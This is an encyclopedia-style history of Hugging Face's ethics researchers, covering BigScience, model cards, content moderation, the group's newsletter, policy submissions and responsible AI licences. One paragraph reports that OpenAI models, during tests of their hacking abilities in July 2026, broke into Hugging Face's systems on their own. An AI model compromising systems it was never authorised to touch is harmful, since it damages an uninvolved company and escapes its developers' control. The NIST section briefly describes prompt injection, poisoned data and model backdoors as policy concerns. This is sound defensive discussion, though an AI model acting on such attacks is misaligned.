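# Hugging Face's Ethics and Society group: its founding and organization since 2021

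## How the group formed, 2021 to spring 2022

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hugging Face Hub, the main public platform for sharing AI models. Anyone can publish, download and discuss models, datasets and demos on the site. Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded the company in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers. They later turned it towards open-source tools for machine learning, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

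Since 2021, Hugging Face has employed researchers who work on the ethics, documentation, environmental impact and regulation of AI. "The Ethics and Society team" loosely refers to two overlapping groups. The Ethics and Society regulars are an open discussion group with members from across the company. Machine Learning and Society (ML & Society) is a dedicated research team that dates its founding to June 2022. Several of the people behind these groups joined the company or took up this kind of work during 2021, and most of their joint work in that first year was part of BigScience, a large volunteer research project.

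### The company in 2021

Hugging Face was then a small firm with a large user base. Bloomberg reported that the ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell would join the company, which it said had 50 employees, more than 5,000 organizations using its platform and more than 300 paying customers. By October it had 60 employees, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*. The Hub held about 20,000 projects, and Delangue, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that about a quarter of them used model cards.

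A model card is a short document in which developers describe what a model is for, how well it works and where it falls short. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format at Google in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card runs one or two pages, with sections including intended uses, training data and ethical considerations. Above all, the researchers wanted developers to break test results down by group. Otherwise, a model with a low average error rate could fail badly for, say, older women with dark skin, and nobody would notice until those people started using it.

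Mitchell later explained the thinking behind model cards to Muller in *Machine Learning Experts*, an interview on Hugging Face's blog. She said engineers care about launches, so a required document that counts as a launch would get their attention when general talk of fairness had not. She credited the idea of a standard artifact to Timnit Gebru, who was working on similar datasheets for datasets. Hugging Face was already recommending model cards to its users before it hired Mitchell, who had led their design.

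### BigScience

Late in 2020 Wolf began talking with Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée, of the two French public bodies that built and ran the supercomputer Jean Zay. They discussed what its nearly 2,700 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, could do for the field. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), they soon settled on a very large language model, with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Companies were already training such models, but mostly in private, and neither outside researchers nor the people most exposed to harm had any say. The request for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values.

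Akiki and colleagues date the start of BigScience to January 2021, while *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) gives May 2021, the month of the project's public launch. The organized work ended with a closing workshop on 27 May 2022.

The usual figure of over 1,000 participants may overstate how many people contributed to the released work. More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions for only 365 of them. That is still a very large collaboration for machine learning, and the great majority of the work was unpaid.

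Ten proposed working groups grew into 30. Many dealt with modelling and engineering. Others took on questions that developers of large models had tended to leave until after training:

- The ethics group drafted an ethical charter, a statement of the values that participants agreed to work by. It took a pluralist approach, in which people may rank the values differently but may not dismiss any of them. Drafting alternated between fortnightly calls and written comments, and participants adopted the last version through a questionnaire, which reached more people at the price of less discussion.
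- The legal scholars held a week-long hackathon in which 30 of them studied the law in different countries. The ethical and legal work also produced a responsible AI licence, which forbids listed harmful uses of the model.
- The data governance group asked who should control the text that goes into a language model, and how.

That last group produced the most ambitious proposal. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) called for a new international body, a Data Stewardship Organization, through which the people who hold rights in language data would share in decisions about its use. One of the eight values listed to guide it, "Autonomy, Consent & Contestation", covers the right of individuals and communities to control whether public resources include their language data. The paper's authors included Yacine Jernite,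 Sasha Luccioni and Mitchell of Hugging Face, with Jernite listed first and Mitchell last.

The project's two main products were ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte dataset in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, and BLOOM, the model that the participants trained on it. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*), which put it on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. The project released the model in early July 2022, with a model card.

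The values shaped how participants built ROOTS, but only in part. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of the text, partly through hackathons with local research communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The remaining 38% came from an existing web crawl, which the team filtered with the help of native speakers. The corpus still held about 1,322 gigabytes of text in languages of Eurasia and 0.4 gigabytes in languages of Africa. Choosing sources carefully could add more languages, but it could not provide similar amounts of text for all of them.

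Privacy required a harder compromise. Members of the project built software to detect and mask personal details in more than 100 languages. Laurençon and colleagues report that the volume of data and the fixed slot on the supercomputer kept them from using it, partly because they could not fully assess its effect on the text. They used simpler pattern matching instead, in an effort led jointly by Mitchell and Luccioni. Akiki and colleagues describe the same pressure across the whole project. Ideally, the groups would have set the rules for governing data first, then searched for sources, then cleaned the data. Because the supercomputer was already booked, they had to do much of this at the same time, and Akiki and colleagues report that some aspects went better than others.

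BigScience was presented as an open collective, but it also depended on Hugging Face. It never became a legal entity, so it could not hire staff or pay contributors. Most discussion took place in the company's Slack workspace, and two Hugging Face employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. When consensus was too slow to meet a deadline, the company often assigned people to do the work. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved the same results without the company's involvement.

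This helps explain why the later research team names BigScience as its origin. In a post for its third anniversary, the team recalled that the project had given people studying regulation, social effects and the environment direct access to the technical development of a large model (Hugging Face, 2025). As BigScience wound down, some employees wanted to keep a space for such research, and they saw that the Hub gave them an unusual view of how different communities build and use AI. The team wrote this account years later, but records from the time support it. The BLOOM paper lists Jernite, Luccioni, Mitchell and the philosopher Giada Pistilli, all then at Hugging Face, among the contributors on broader impacts. In June 2022 the four and the programme manager Suzana Ilić also wrote *Social Context of LLMs*, an overview of the project's ethical and legal work.

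### Jernite and Luccioni

Jernite, who later headed ML & Society, trained as a machine learning researcher. According to the contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, Jernite did a doctorate at New York University from 2012 to 2018, working on language modelling and medical uses of machine learning, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook's AI lab, FAIR, working on automatic summarization and question answering.

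In BigScience, Jernite coordinated the work on data and the interdisciplinary research. Laurençon and colleagues credit Jernite with defining the primary goals of the ROOTS effort and with contributing sourcing tools and early cleaning scripts. During the project, the future head of the team worked on both governance proposals and the code that prepared the data.

Luccioni left a job as an AI researcher at Morgan Stanley in 2019 because she was troubled by AI's greenhouse gas emissions and water use, according to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*. Trellis, writing in retrospect, places her at Hugging Face in 2021 as its first AI and climate lead. She may have received that title later, since her biography in the June 2022 overview describes her as a research scientist studying the environmental and societal impacts of AI. Under either title, her role included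 environmental work from early on. She also worked on the privacy filtering of ROOTS.

### Mitchell's departure from Google

Mitchell was by far the best known of the new arrivals, largely because of how she had left Google. She had worked at Microsoft Research before moving to Google, where she founded the Ethical AI team and led it with Gebru. In 2020 she and Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The title compares such models to parrots that put words together by probability, without understanding them. Akiki and colleagues name the paper as part of the background to BigScience.

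Google's managers objected to the paper, and Bloomberg reported that the company dismissed Gebru after she refused to retract it. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru said Google fired her after she raised questions during the dispute about its treatment of Black employees. Google said she had resigned.

Mitchell stayed at Google and criticized it publicly. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her corporate email, and on 19 February it fired her. Google said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment.

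Mitchell attributed her firing to retaliation. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quoted her message from that day, which said that Gebru's firing had traumatized the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". TIME reported in a later profile that Mitchell and Gebru say Google forced them out after the paper. These accounts conflict less over whether Mitchell went through company files than over why Google fired her, which the public statements do not settle.

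She left without severance pay and needed money quickly, so she took consulting work, some of it for start-ups. She told Tech Brew that she had first looked to the other big technology companies, where she had friends. Consulting made her think more seriously about smaller firms and about jobs in government and regulation.

### Her arrival at Hugging Face

Sources give three different months for Margaret Mitchell's start. Tech Brew says she joined in August 2021. Bloomberg reported before she began that she planned to start in October. Her page in The Org's staff directory, *Margaret Mitchell*, gives November.

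October is the best-supported start date. Bloomberg had interviewed both Mitchell and Delangue, and the notes to EqualAI's podcast episode *Dr. Margaret Mitchell* also place her arrival in the autumn. August may simply be when the hiring was agreed or announced. The directory is weak evidence because it lists her as leaving Google in April 2021, two months after Google fired her. A November start would also be hard to reconcile with an October interview that describes her as already in the job.

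Her reasons for joining were fairly consistent across interviews. She had spent years fitting ethical processes onto companies that had not planned for them, and she wanted to work somewhere she would not have to. She told Bloomberg that Hugging Face already had "a lot of basic ethical values in place". She also wanted to write code again. She told Muller that many of the people who have to fill in model cards are engineers who would rather launch their model, and that at Hugging Face she could standardize the process and automate much of it.

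BigScience also drew Mitchell to Hugging Face. She had sat in on some meetings, found people there she respected, and accepted an invitation to take charge of data governance. When Tech Brew asked whether she worried that wider access to language models would speed up their harms, she distinguished the company from BigScience and praised BigScience's care over values. Her answer gave a good reason to join BigScience but left largely open whether the company's main business would speed up those harms.

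Bloomberg reported that she would begin with tools for checking whether training datasets are biased, and Tech Brew described her as leading data governance. She told Muller that she was also working on research protocols and more inclusive hiring. "We want to not build a side AI ethics team," Delangue told Bloomberg; he wanted ethics to be part of everyone's job. Within a year the company nonetheless had a dedicated research team in ML & Society.

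One of the two goals Mitchell set herself in the October interview was to make documentation for datasets and models so normal within one year that leaving it out would seem strange. She thought this was achievable, and named Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that had started to use model cards or something like them. Delangue's figure of a quarter suggests that Hugging Face's own site was still far from this goal.

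Mitchell's five-year goal was to give people a right to contest the use of their writing in training datasets, since they had no way to object. She acknowledged that this was a research problem as much as a legal one. Someone has to find the disputed text among terabytes of data and then work out how to remove its influence from a model already trained on it. She also hoped to see the end of a system in which whoever finds data owns it. The right to contest closely matches the value of contestation in the BigScience governance paper, on which she was the senior author.

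None of the 2021 reports gives Margaret Mitchell the title Chief Ethics Scientist, which she later held. The title was in use by 12 May 2022, when the TWIML AI Podcast's *Data Rights, Quantification and Governance for Ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell* (2022) introduced her as "chief ethics scientist and researcher". A month later, her biography in the BigScience overview still described her only as a researcher working on ethical AI.

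## An open group and a dedicated team, 2022 to 2024

In September 2022 the Ethics and Society regulars wrote in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* that it was "critical that we are not a dedicated team". Mitchell signed the statement on their behalf. They argued that a company can take values into account throughout its work only if everyone involved shares the responsibility. However, according to the founding date Hugging Face gave in October 2025, the company already had a dedicated team, ML & Society, three months before this statement.

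Both statements can be true because they describe different but linked groups. On Hugging Face's unfinished web page *Machine Learning and Society*, the research team's members described their research and policy work and said they also contribute to wider discussions of ethics across the company.

The June 2022 date was given retrospectively and needs some caution, since the first newsletter does not mention the team. The name was in use by early 2024, because Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli* lists Pistilli as a team member while she was finishing the doctorate she completed that March. A few researchers may have kept working together after BigScience and taken the name later.

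### Members and tasks

The regulars had no leader and said they came together "as equals". The nearest thing to a list of members is the group's account on the Hugging Face Hub, *Society & Ethics*. Around the end of 2024 its activity feed included posts by Delangue, but many had little to do with ethics, such as those about the opening of a Paris office, a trip to Brazil and an app for trying on clothes. The Hub gathers whatever members post, so the feed shows who had signed up but is little evidence of how much they did for the group.

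The regulars' task was to discuss how machine learning affects society and what part Hugging Face plays in that. They wrote a newsletter and a public page, and invited outsiders to a channel on the chat service Discord.

ML & Society had a more conventional form. Yacine Jernite leads a multidisciplinary team working on the social and regulatory context of machine learning, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's author page for Jernite. In the anniversary post, Hugging Face said the team chooses its work based on what people do on the Hub, so that its research applies to more than one way of building AI. The team also borrows methods from other disciplines where they exist, and publishes data and tools so that outsiders can question its assumptions. It counted more than 60 research outputs in three years, on sustainability, people's control over how AI affects them, and the economics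 and regulation of AI.

In practice, many of the same people did both kinds of work. Jernite, Luccioni, Mitchell and Pistilli all wrote for the regulars' newsletter. Jernite also ran the research team, and Luccioni led the work on climate.

Mitchell's job as Chief Ethics Scientist was broader. In a podcast interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), she said the company had created the role for a computer scientist who could translate human values into its actions and public statements. She advised on priorities and worked on things people needed that nobody else was building, such as watermarks for AI output. She did not mention any power to stop a launch.

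Pistilli joined in May 2022 as Principal Ethicist. From 2019 she had led a small company's research on the ethics of chatbots for French local governments while writing a doctorate on conversational AI at the Sorbonne. She had also co-chaired BigScience's ethical and legal working group and coordinated the drafting of its charter. Her CV also lists training in political science and a traineeship with the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) still listed her as Principal Ethicist in November 2023.

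Her CV lists two duties at Hugging Face, researching AI ethics and leading content moderation and content policy. The second duty complicates the idea of shared responsibility, because it meant that one person led a large part of the company's practical ethics work.

### Six kinds of ethical work

The regulars also tried to show users what ethical machine learning looks like. They analyzed the demos, called Spaces, that people had uploaded to the Hub, and sorted them into six categories. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* defines them as follows:

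- **Rigorous** projects look for their own failures, protect privacy and tell users about their limits.
- **Consentful** projects support the self-determination of the people who use a technology or feel its effects.
- **Socially conscious** projects show how technology can help social, environmental or scientific causes.
- **Sustainable** projects look for ways to make machine learning itself less damaging to the environment.
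- **Inclusive** projects widen the range of people who build machine learning and benefit from it.
- **Inquisitive** projects expose inequality and power structures, and push the field to rethink its part in them.

On the group's public page, Hugging Face gives examples of rigorous work, including models with good model cards, test results broken down by group, and demonstrations of models that fail for people of a particular gender or skin type.

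The categories were labels to help people find good examples, and people could publish on the Hub without one. This fitted the general approach of the regulars, who had declined in their first newsletter to offer a company-wide list of values and preferred to work out what mattered project by project. Consent became an exception when Hugging Face named it a core value in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), one that applied to both what users see on the Hub and how models represent people.

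### From discussion to rules

There is a good practical case for sharing responsibility for ethics, because product staff can ignore a separate ethics team and managers can break it up. Mitchell had seen Google's Ethical AI team lose both its leaders within months. But if everyone is responsible, it may be hard to say who should answer for a failure. Moderation is a test of both points, because it is where Hugging Face decides what it will host.

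The company's first well-known case came in June 2022, within weeks of Pistilli's arrival. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had built a language model, GPT-4chan, using more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages there and uploaded the model to the Hub.

According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its terms of service let it remove anything that concerned it. Three days after the upload, Delangue wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let anyone try it with a click. Staff later blocked access completely.

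In August 2022 the company published a content policy with guidelines for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, the policy only invited the public to discuss what the rules should be. In June 2023 a single policy for all content replaced it, which listed what the company would restrict. Staff would also consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

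Earlier that year, the regulars had named the same three considerations in their third newsletter, in almost the same words. Ideas from an open discussion group thus appeared in the platform's rules within months, which is some of the best evidence that their approach worked. Hugging Face said in its announcement that staff from several teams drafted the policy. Pistilli, the content policy lead, was also the newsletter's second-listed author, so the ideas may have reached the policy through her.

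The third newsletter describes two other changes to the product: new model cards for the most-downloaded models and a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material. In the 2025 interview, Mitchell acknowledged a limit to such work, saying that a company might want to act responsibly but lose its users to a competitor if it moved too slowly.

### What happens when someone reports a model

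Hugging Face began letting users report models and demos in the week of the first newsletter. Under the current procedure, described in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user opens a menu on the repository, which is the page and files of a model, dataset or demo. The user chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, something not working, or other) and writes a description. This opens a public discussion on the repository's page. Reports about individual comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

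The third newsletter explains what can follow. The company asks the repository's owner to make reasonable efforts to address the report, and its own staff can also act. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers four measures:

- showing the model less prominently in feeds and trending lists;
- asking for a gate, so that people need permission to download it;
- asking for the model to be made private;
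- disabling access to it.

In a 2023 case, for example, a user had uploaded a model that apparently generated audio of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. Hugging Face's representative wrote in the public report thread, *Ethical issue(s)*, that the model relied on software whose licence prohibited political use, and that impersonating someone without consent broke the Hub's rules. The company would therefore disable the repository "until further review", and anyone who disagreed could reply in the thread.

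That was fairly transparent, but the rule against impersonation should also have covered President Joe Biden. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a company co-founder had removed one of the Xi models, while very similar models of Biden stayed online. A user in the thread asked about this difference.

Gorwa and Veale found a partly redacted takedown request for the model, dated 22 August 2023, in Hugging Face's public records. After journalists reported on their research, the company revealed more of the request and said it came from the rights holder, but Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether there had been official pressure behind it. A second repository, named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname that critics use for Xi, disappeared without any published request.

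The company has since set out more formal options. According to *Hugging Face content policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the policy in force in August 2026 allowed the company to remove content or suspend accounts. Users could send complaints about moderation to the company's legal address.

### Who answers for enforcement

Later reporting suggests that Hugging Face found it harder to enforce its rules than to write them. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described image models designed to recreate the likenesses of real people. Users had copied them to the Hub after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned them under pressure from payment processors. People had used such models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

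Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* argued that the company was failing to live up to its values, and quoted the first newsletter's words about responsibility. Hugging Face executives had called for an end to deepfake pornography in a Teen Vogue article the year before. In 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the Hub still carried such tools, although the content policy banned sexual content created without explicit consent. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also mentions reports of harmful uploads in its guide to the platform, *Hugging Face*.

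These cases do not prove that shared responsibility was the cause. The Hub already held more than 300,000 models by August 2023, and a dedicated ethics team could also have missed some of them. But the cases show a weakness in the reporting system. Asking an owner to respond is sensible when a model lacks a warning or a good description, but it is unlikely to help when the owner uploaded the model to get around another site's ban. Someone at the company then has to look for such models and remove them, and neither the newsletters nor the public procedure names a person or team with that duty. Pistilli led the policy, but a co-founder made at least one of the best-known decisions.

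### The newsletter

The regulars promised an issue every season, at each equinox and solstice. Seven came out in a little over two years:

| Issue | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 September 2022 | The group's aims and approach |
| 2 | Late 2022 or early 2023 | Bias in machine learning |
| 3 | First half of 2023 | Openness and safeguards on the Hub |
| 4 | 26 June 2023 | Bias in text-to-image models |
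| 5 | Between June 2023 and June 2024 | Lawmakers and AI policy |
| 6 | 24 June 2024 | Data quality |
| 7 | 13 January 2025 | AI agents |

The group published its seasonal newsletter on schedule for the first year, then slowed down. On that schedule, the eighth issue would have come out by June 2024 and the tenth by the end of that year. Mitchell still called it a "seasonal newsletter" when the seventh issue appeared. There is no sign of an eighth issue as of December 2026.

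The later issues focused less on how the group worked and more on research. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023), the regulars presented tools for finding stereotypes in image models, including one that averages the faces a model generates for a given profession. They warned that bias matters much more when police use such a model to sketch suspects than when a designer can correct the picture. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* defines good data as data that suits its purpose. A model that predicts heart disease needs patients' detailed histories, for example, but usually not their phone numbers.

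The seventh issue, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), took the firmest position. It argued that risk grows as people give up control, and recommended that nobody develop fully autonomous agents. It set out five levels of autonomy for systems that can act towards a goal with some independence from their users, from a model with no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. The authors adapted these levels from a post about smolagents, Hugging Face's own software for building agents. They were evidently free to criticize a technology their colleagues were working on.

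The author lists give a rough idea of how many people took part. The third issue lists nine people and the sixth lists ten, with Jernite, Luccioni, Mitchell, Pistilli and their colleague Irene Solaiman on both. Fewer than ten people may have written the sixth issue, since only Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee signed it and appear in its suggested citation. Mitchell wrote the seventh with Ghosh, Pistilli and Luccioni.

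The same people kept writing after the newsletter stopped, but under their own names. A list of Hugging Face posts from 2025 includes pieces by Pistilli on emotional bonds with AI companions, Kaffee on digital sovereignty, and Jernite on what European rules mean for open-source developers.

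## Work with policy and legal staff, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, Hugging Face's ethics researchers worked with Irene Solaiman, who led the company's public policy, and with its legal staff. Together they answered government consultations, worked on licences and explained new laws to developers.

Solaiman had already worked on how openly to release AI models, a problem central to Hugging Face's business. In 2019 she led OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and recommended publishing new models in phases to leave time for testing and safeguards. According to her profile in MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35, openness lets more people check a model but also misuse it, while secrecy may limit harm but concentrate power. She also started OpenAI's research on bias and social impact. She then spent nearly a year as an AI policy manager at the property company Zillow before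 joining Hugging Face, according to TechCrunch's *Women In AI*.

Irene Solaiman had joined Hugging Face by 1 August 2022, the date of the earliest policy post on her company profile, Hugging Face's *Irene Solaiman*. The post commented on plans for a national AI research resource in the United States. An undated speaker page, FWD50's *Irene Solaiman*, calls her Policy Director. She was Head of Global Policy by December 2023, according to her biography for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Irene Solaiman* (2023). Her Wikipedia article, *Irene Solaiman*, as of March 2026, says she became Chief Policy Officer in 2025. It also omits the Policy Director title and dates the Head of Global Policy title to 2022, so it isn't a reliable source for exact dates.

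### Who writes the submissions

In an April 2024 post, Solaiman, Jernite, Mitchell, Ghosh and Kaffee described Hugging Face's policy work as "a multidisciplinary and cross-organizational workstream". The work drew on the Ethics and Society regulars, the legal team, and engineers working on subjects such as healthcare and art, and did not belong to a communications or global affairs department.

People who study a subject can help write the company's position on it. Jernite uploaded the first ten documents to *policy-docs*, Hugging Face's public folder of submissions, according to its file history. Ghosh later replaced one file to add a credit for Bruna Trevelin, who worked on the legal side. The uploads don't establish who drafted the documents, but the correction suggests that the company credits individual contributors in at least some submissions.

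Most responses are nonetheless written on behalf of the company as a whole. Only four entries in its list of policy documents include a person's name, all for appearances or statements before lawmakers. Some European comments also appeared as blog posts under the names of Jernite or Kaffee. The April 2024 post does not explain who approves a draft or settles a disagreement between, say, a researcher and a lawyer.

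The arrangement may also have become more formal since then. By May 2026, Solaiman's profile on the Hub listed her as a member of a "Hugging Face Policy Team" and the ML & Society team. Having a chief policy officer and a named team makes policy work look more like an ordinary department, though the company still described it as a cross-organizational workstream.

### Submissions and testimony

The list that Hugging Face was publishing in late May 2026 has 36 entries:

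| Year | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2026, to May | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** | **10** | **4** | **36** |

Seven of the American entries went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards and guidance. This fits the company's research on documentation and testing. The European total includes a response to France's data protection authority and a guide for developers that was not submitted to anyone.

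These figures are probably too low, because the company adds some documents late. Hugging Face listed 27 entries in October 2025. Of the nine it added by May 2026, five were European documents from May 2025 or earlier, including one from 2023. The low count for 2026 may partly reflect these delays.

The busiest year was 2023, when lawmakers were trying to respond to ChatGPT. Delangue testified before the House of Representatives' science committee in June. In September he gave a written statement to the opening meeting of the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of discussions between senators and outside experts. Mitchell submitted a statement to a November meeting.

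Solaiman gave oral evidence to the House of Lords the same month, two months after Hugging Face had responded to a British parliamentary inquiry into large language models. The chief executive made the two most prominent American appearances, but the company also put forward its chief ethics scientist and its head of policy. Solaiman had managed a model release and studied the social effects of such models, and lawmakers could ask about both.

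### The response on AI agents

In January 2026, NIST, a US government agency, issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with a deadline of 9 March. Hugging Face submitted a response, which it dates to February.

The request's five parts covered threats to agents, ways of securing them, ways of testing that security, limits on where agents operate, and wider needs such as research and cooperation. NIST was especially interested in risks that ordinary software does not have. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Other risks come from poisoned training data, or from model backdoors that trigger bad behaviour under certain conditions. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by meeting its stated goal in a way its developers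 did not want.

Poisoned data and backdoors matter directly to Hugging Face because its users download datasets and models that strangers upload. The company's researchers had also written about the risks of agents in the regulars' newsletter a year earlier.

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, catalogued the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. By their count, Hugging Face addressed 20 of the request's questions and sub-questions, covering all five parts, while OpenAI addressed 12 and Anthropic 9. Hugging Face's response evidently went beyond one or two business concerns, though the number of questions addressed is little indication of the quality of the answers.

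Most responding organizations wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several argued that developers cannot rely on a model to refuse harmful instructions, so at least one fixed control must be outside the model. A common proposal was to give agents only the permissions they need, run them in isolated environments and monitor them as they work.

Wallsten and Oh Lam also found that only one respondent, a trade association for app developers, directly raised the danger that security rules written for giant companies could shut out small developers. It is surprising that Hugging Face did not, since it serves many small developers. The omission is modest evidence that its submission was not simply a defence of its customers.

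The guidance NIST was preparing would be voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that courts may use a published standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and that insurers and government buyers may require it. NIST's staff later reviewed the responses in Riggs, Hamin and colleagues' *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*.

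On 11 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

### Charters, licences and model cards

*Stronger Together* (2023) gives the clearest account of how ethical and legal work fit together at Hugging Face. Pistilli, Jernite and Mitchell wrote it with Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who had helped develop responsible AI licences. They argue that an ethical charter, a licence and technical documentation serve different purposes, and that each is weak without the others.

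A charter states shared values about how people *ought* to use a technology, but it can't be enforced in court. A licence turns some of those values into legally binding conditions on how people *shall* use the technology. Documentation such as a model card describes how people *can* use it, including what the model does well and where it fails.

The paper uses BigScience to show how this works. One example is reproducibility, which means that other researchers should be able to repeat a result. A charter can name this as a value, but the licence then has to let people study and reuse the model, and the model card has to list the hardware they need. Otherwise, researchers might not have the right to repeat the work or might not know how.

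Accessibility was harder, because making a powerful model easy to obtain also makes it easier to misuse. BigScience's charter balanced accessibility against responsibility, so the project's licence let anyone use and share the model but banned a list of harmful uses. The project also wrote the model card so that people without technical training could understand it.

Test results can in turn influence the licence and the charter. If testing shows that a model tends to produce a kind of harmful output, the people drafting the licence have a reason to forbid uses where that output would do damage. Results can also show that a value in the charter is unrealistic and needs rethinking.

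BigScience's licence is one of the Open and Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL). An ordinary open-source licence such as the MIT licence lets people do nearly anything with the code if they keep the copyright and permission notices. An OpenRAIL licence gives similarly broad access but restricts how people use the model. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include at least the same restrictions, much as some open-source licences require people to share their improvements on the same terms.

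A later licence, for the code-writing project BigCode, applied the same idea to documentation. People who shared the original model had to keep its model card, and those who shared a modified version had to document their changes in a card of equal or better quality.

The weak point of these licences is enforcement. Pistilli and colleagues explain that a licence may rest on copyright law, contract law or both, depending on the country. In France, for example, a copyright holder must choose between the two kinds of claim. They leave how to enforce such licences for others to study. Someone also has to notice a breach and be willing to pay for a lawsuit, which is unlikely when an anonymous user runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

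Hugging Face can remove a model from the Hub, as it did in the Xi Jinping case, without the expense of going to court. But removal doesn't affect copies elsewhere, and it depends on the company choosing to act.

The paper also warns against treating legality as proof of ethical conduct. For instance, US copyright law may allow a company to train a model on artists' work without asking them, even though the artists consider it wrong. Likewise, a company that is transparent about collecting all of its users' personal data is easier for outsiders to hold to account, but its transparency does not make the collection acceptable.

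### European rules and consent

Pistilli and colleagues expected model cards to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2023. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places stricter requirements on uses it considers high-risk, including some in education and critical infrastructure. Developers of high-risk systems must document how those systems work, and much of the required information already belongs in a good model card.

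These duties depend partly on what a system is for, and an open-source developer who publishes a general model may not know whether someone else will use it to write jokes or mark exams. In December 2024 Hugging Face published a guide to the Act for open-source developers, written by Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite. Jernite followed it in August 2025 with an article on the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks.

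The company was trying to influence the details of these rules at the same time. It commented on all three drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models between November 2024 and March 2025. Ten days after the guide came out, Jernite published comments on how the first draft handled systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The same people were explaining the law to developers and lobbying over how regulators should apply it. This probably made the guide better informed, but it also meant that its authors were not neutral.

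Trevelin also worked with Pistilli on *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), a chapter for a Cambridge University Press collection. The chapter is about why generative AI strains the usual idea of consent, both for the personal data that goes into a model and for the new text, sound or images that come out. For example, a singer might agree to let a company train a model on some recordings without being able to foresee every song the model could produce in that voice.

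The chapter discusses a problem that *Stronger Together* raised only briefly. It is also relevant to Hugging Face's rules on consent. A permission form can record what someone agreed to at the time of training, but it is much less useful for judging whether that person would accept a particular imitation years later.

The bylines of the two legal specialists do not establish their exact job titles or whether either still worked at Hugging Face in December 2026. Muñoz Ferrandis gave Hugging Face in Spain as an affiliation in 2023 but is not credited on the April 2024 policy post or the guide to the AI Act, which may indicate a departure or only a change of duties. Trevelin wrote with the company's researchers from at least December 2024 to July 2025.

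### The legal hackathons

BigScience's legal hackathon became a yearly event, which people from the project now run with non-profit organizations. Participants produce legal resources, especially on licences and rights over personal data, for people who use AI or suffer its effects.

The brief for the Data & Society and BigScience hackathon is headed "March 2025", but this is almost certainly a mistake for March 2026, because its reading list includes a nurses' union's response to President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Data & Society, the partner that year, is a non-profit that researches the social effects of technology.

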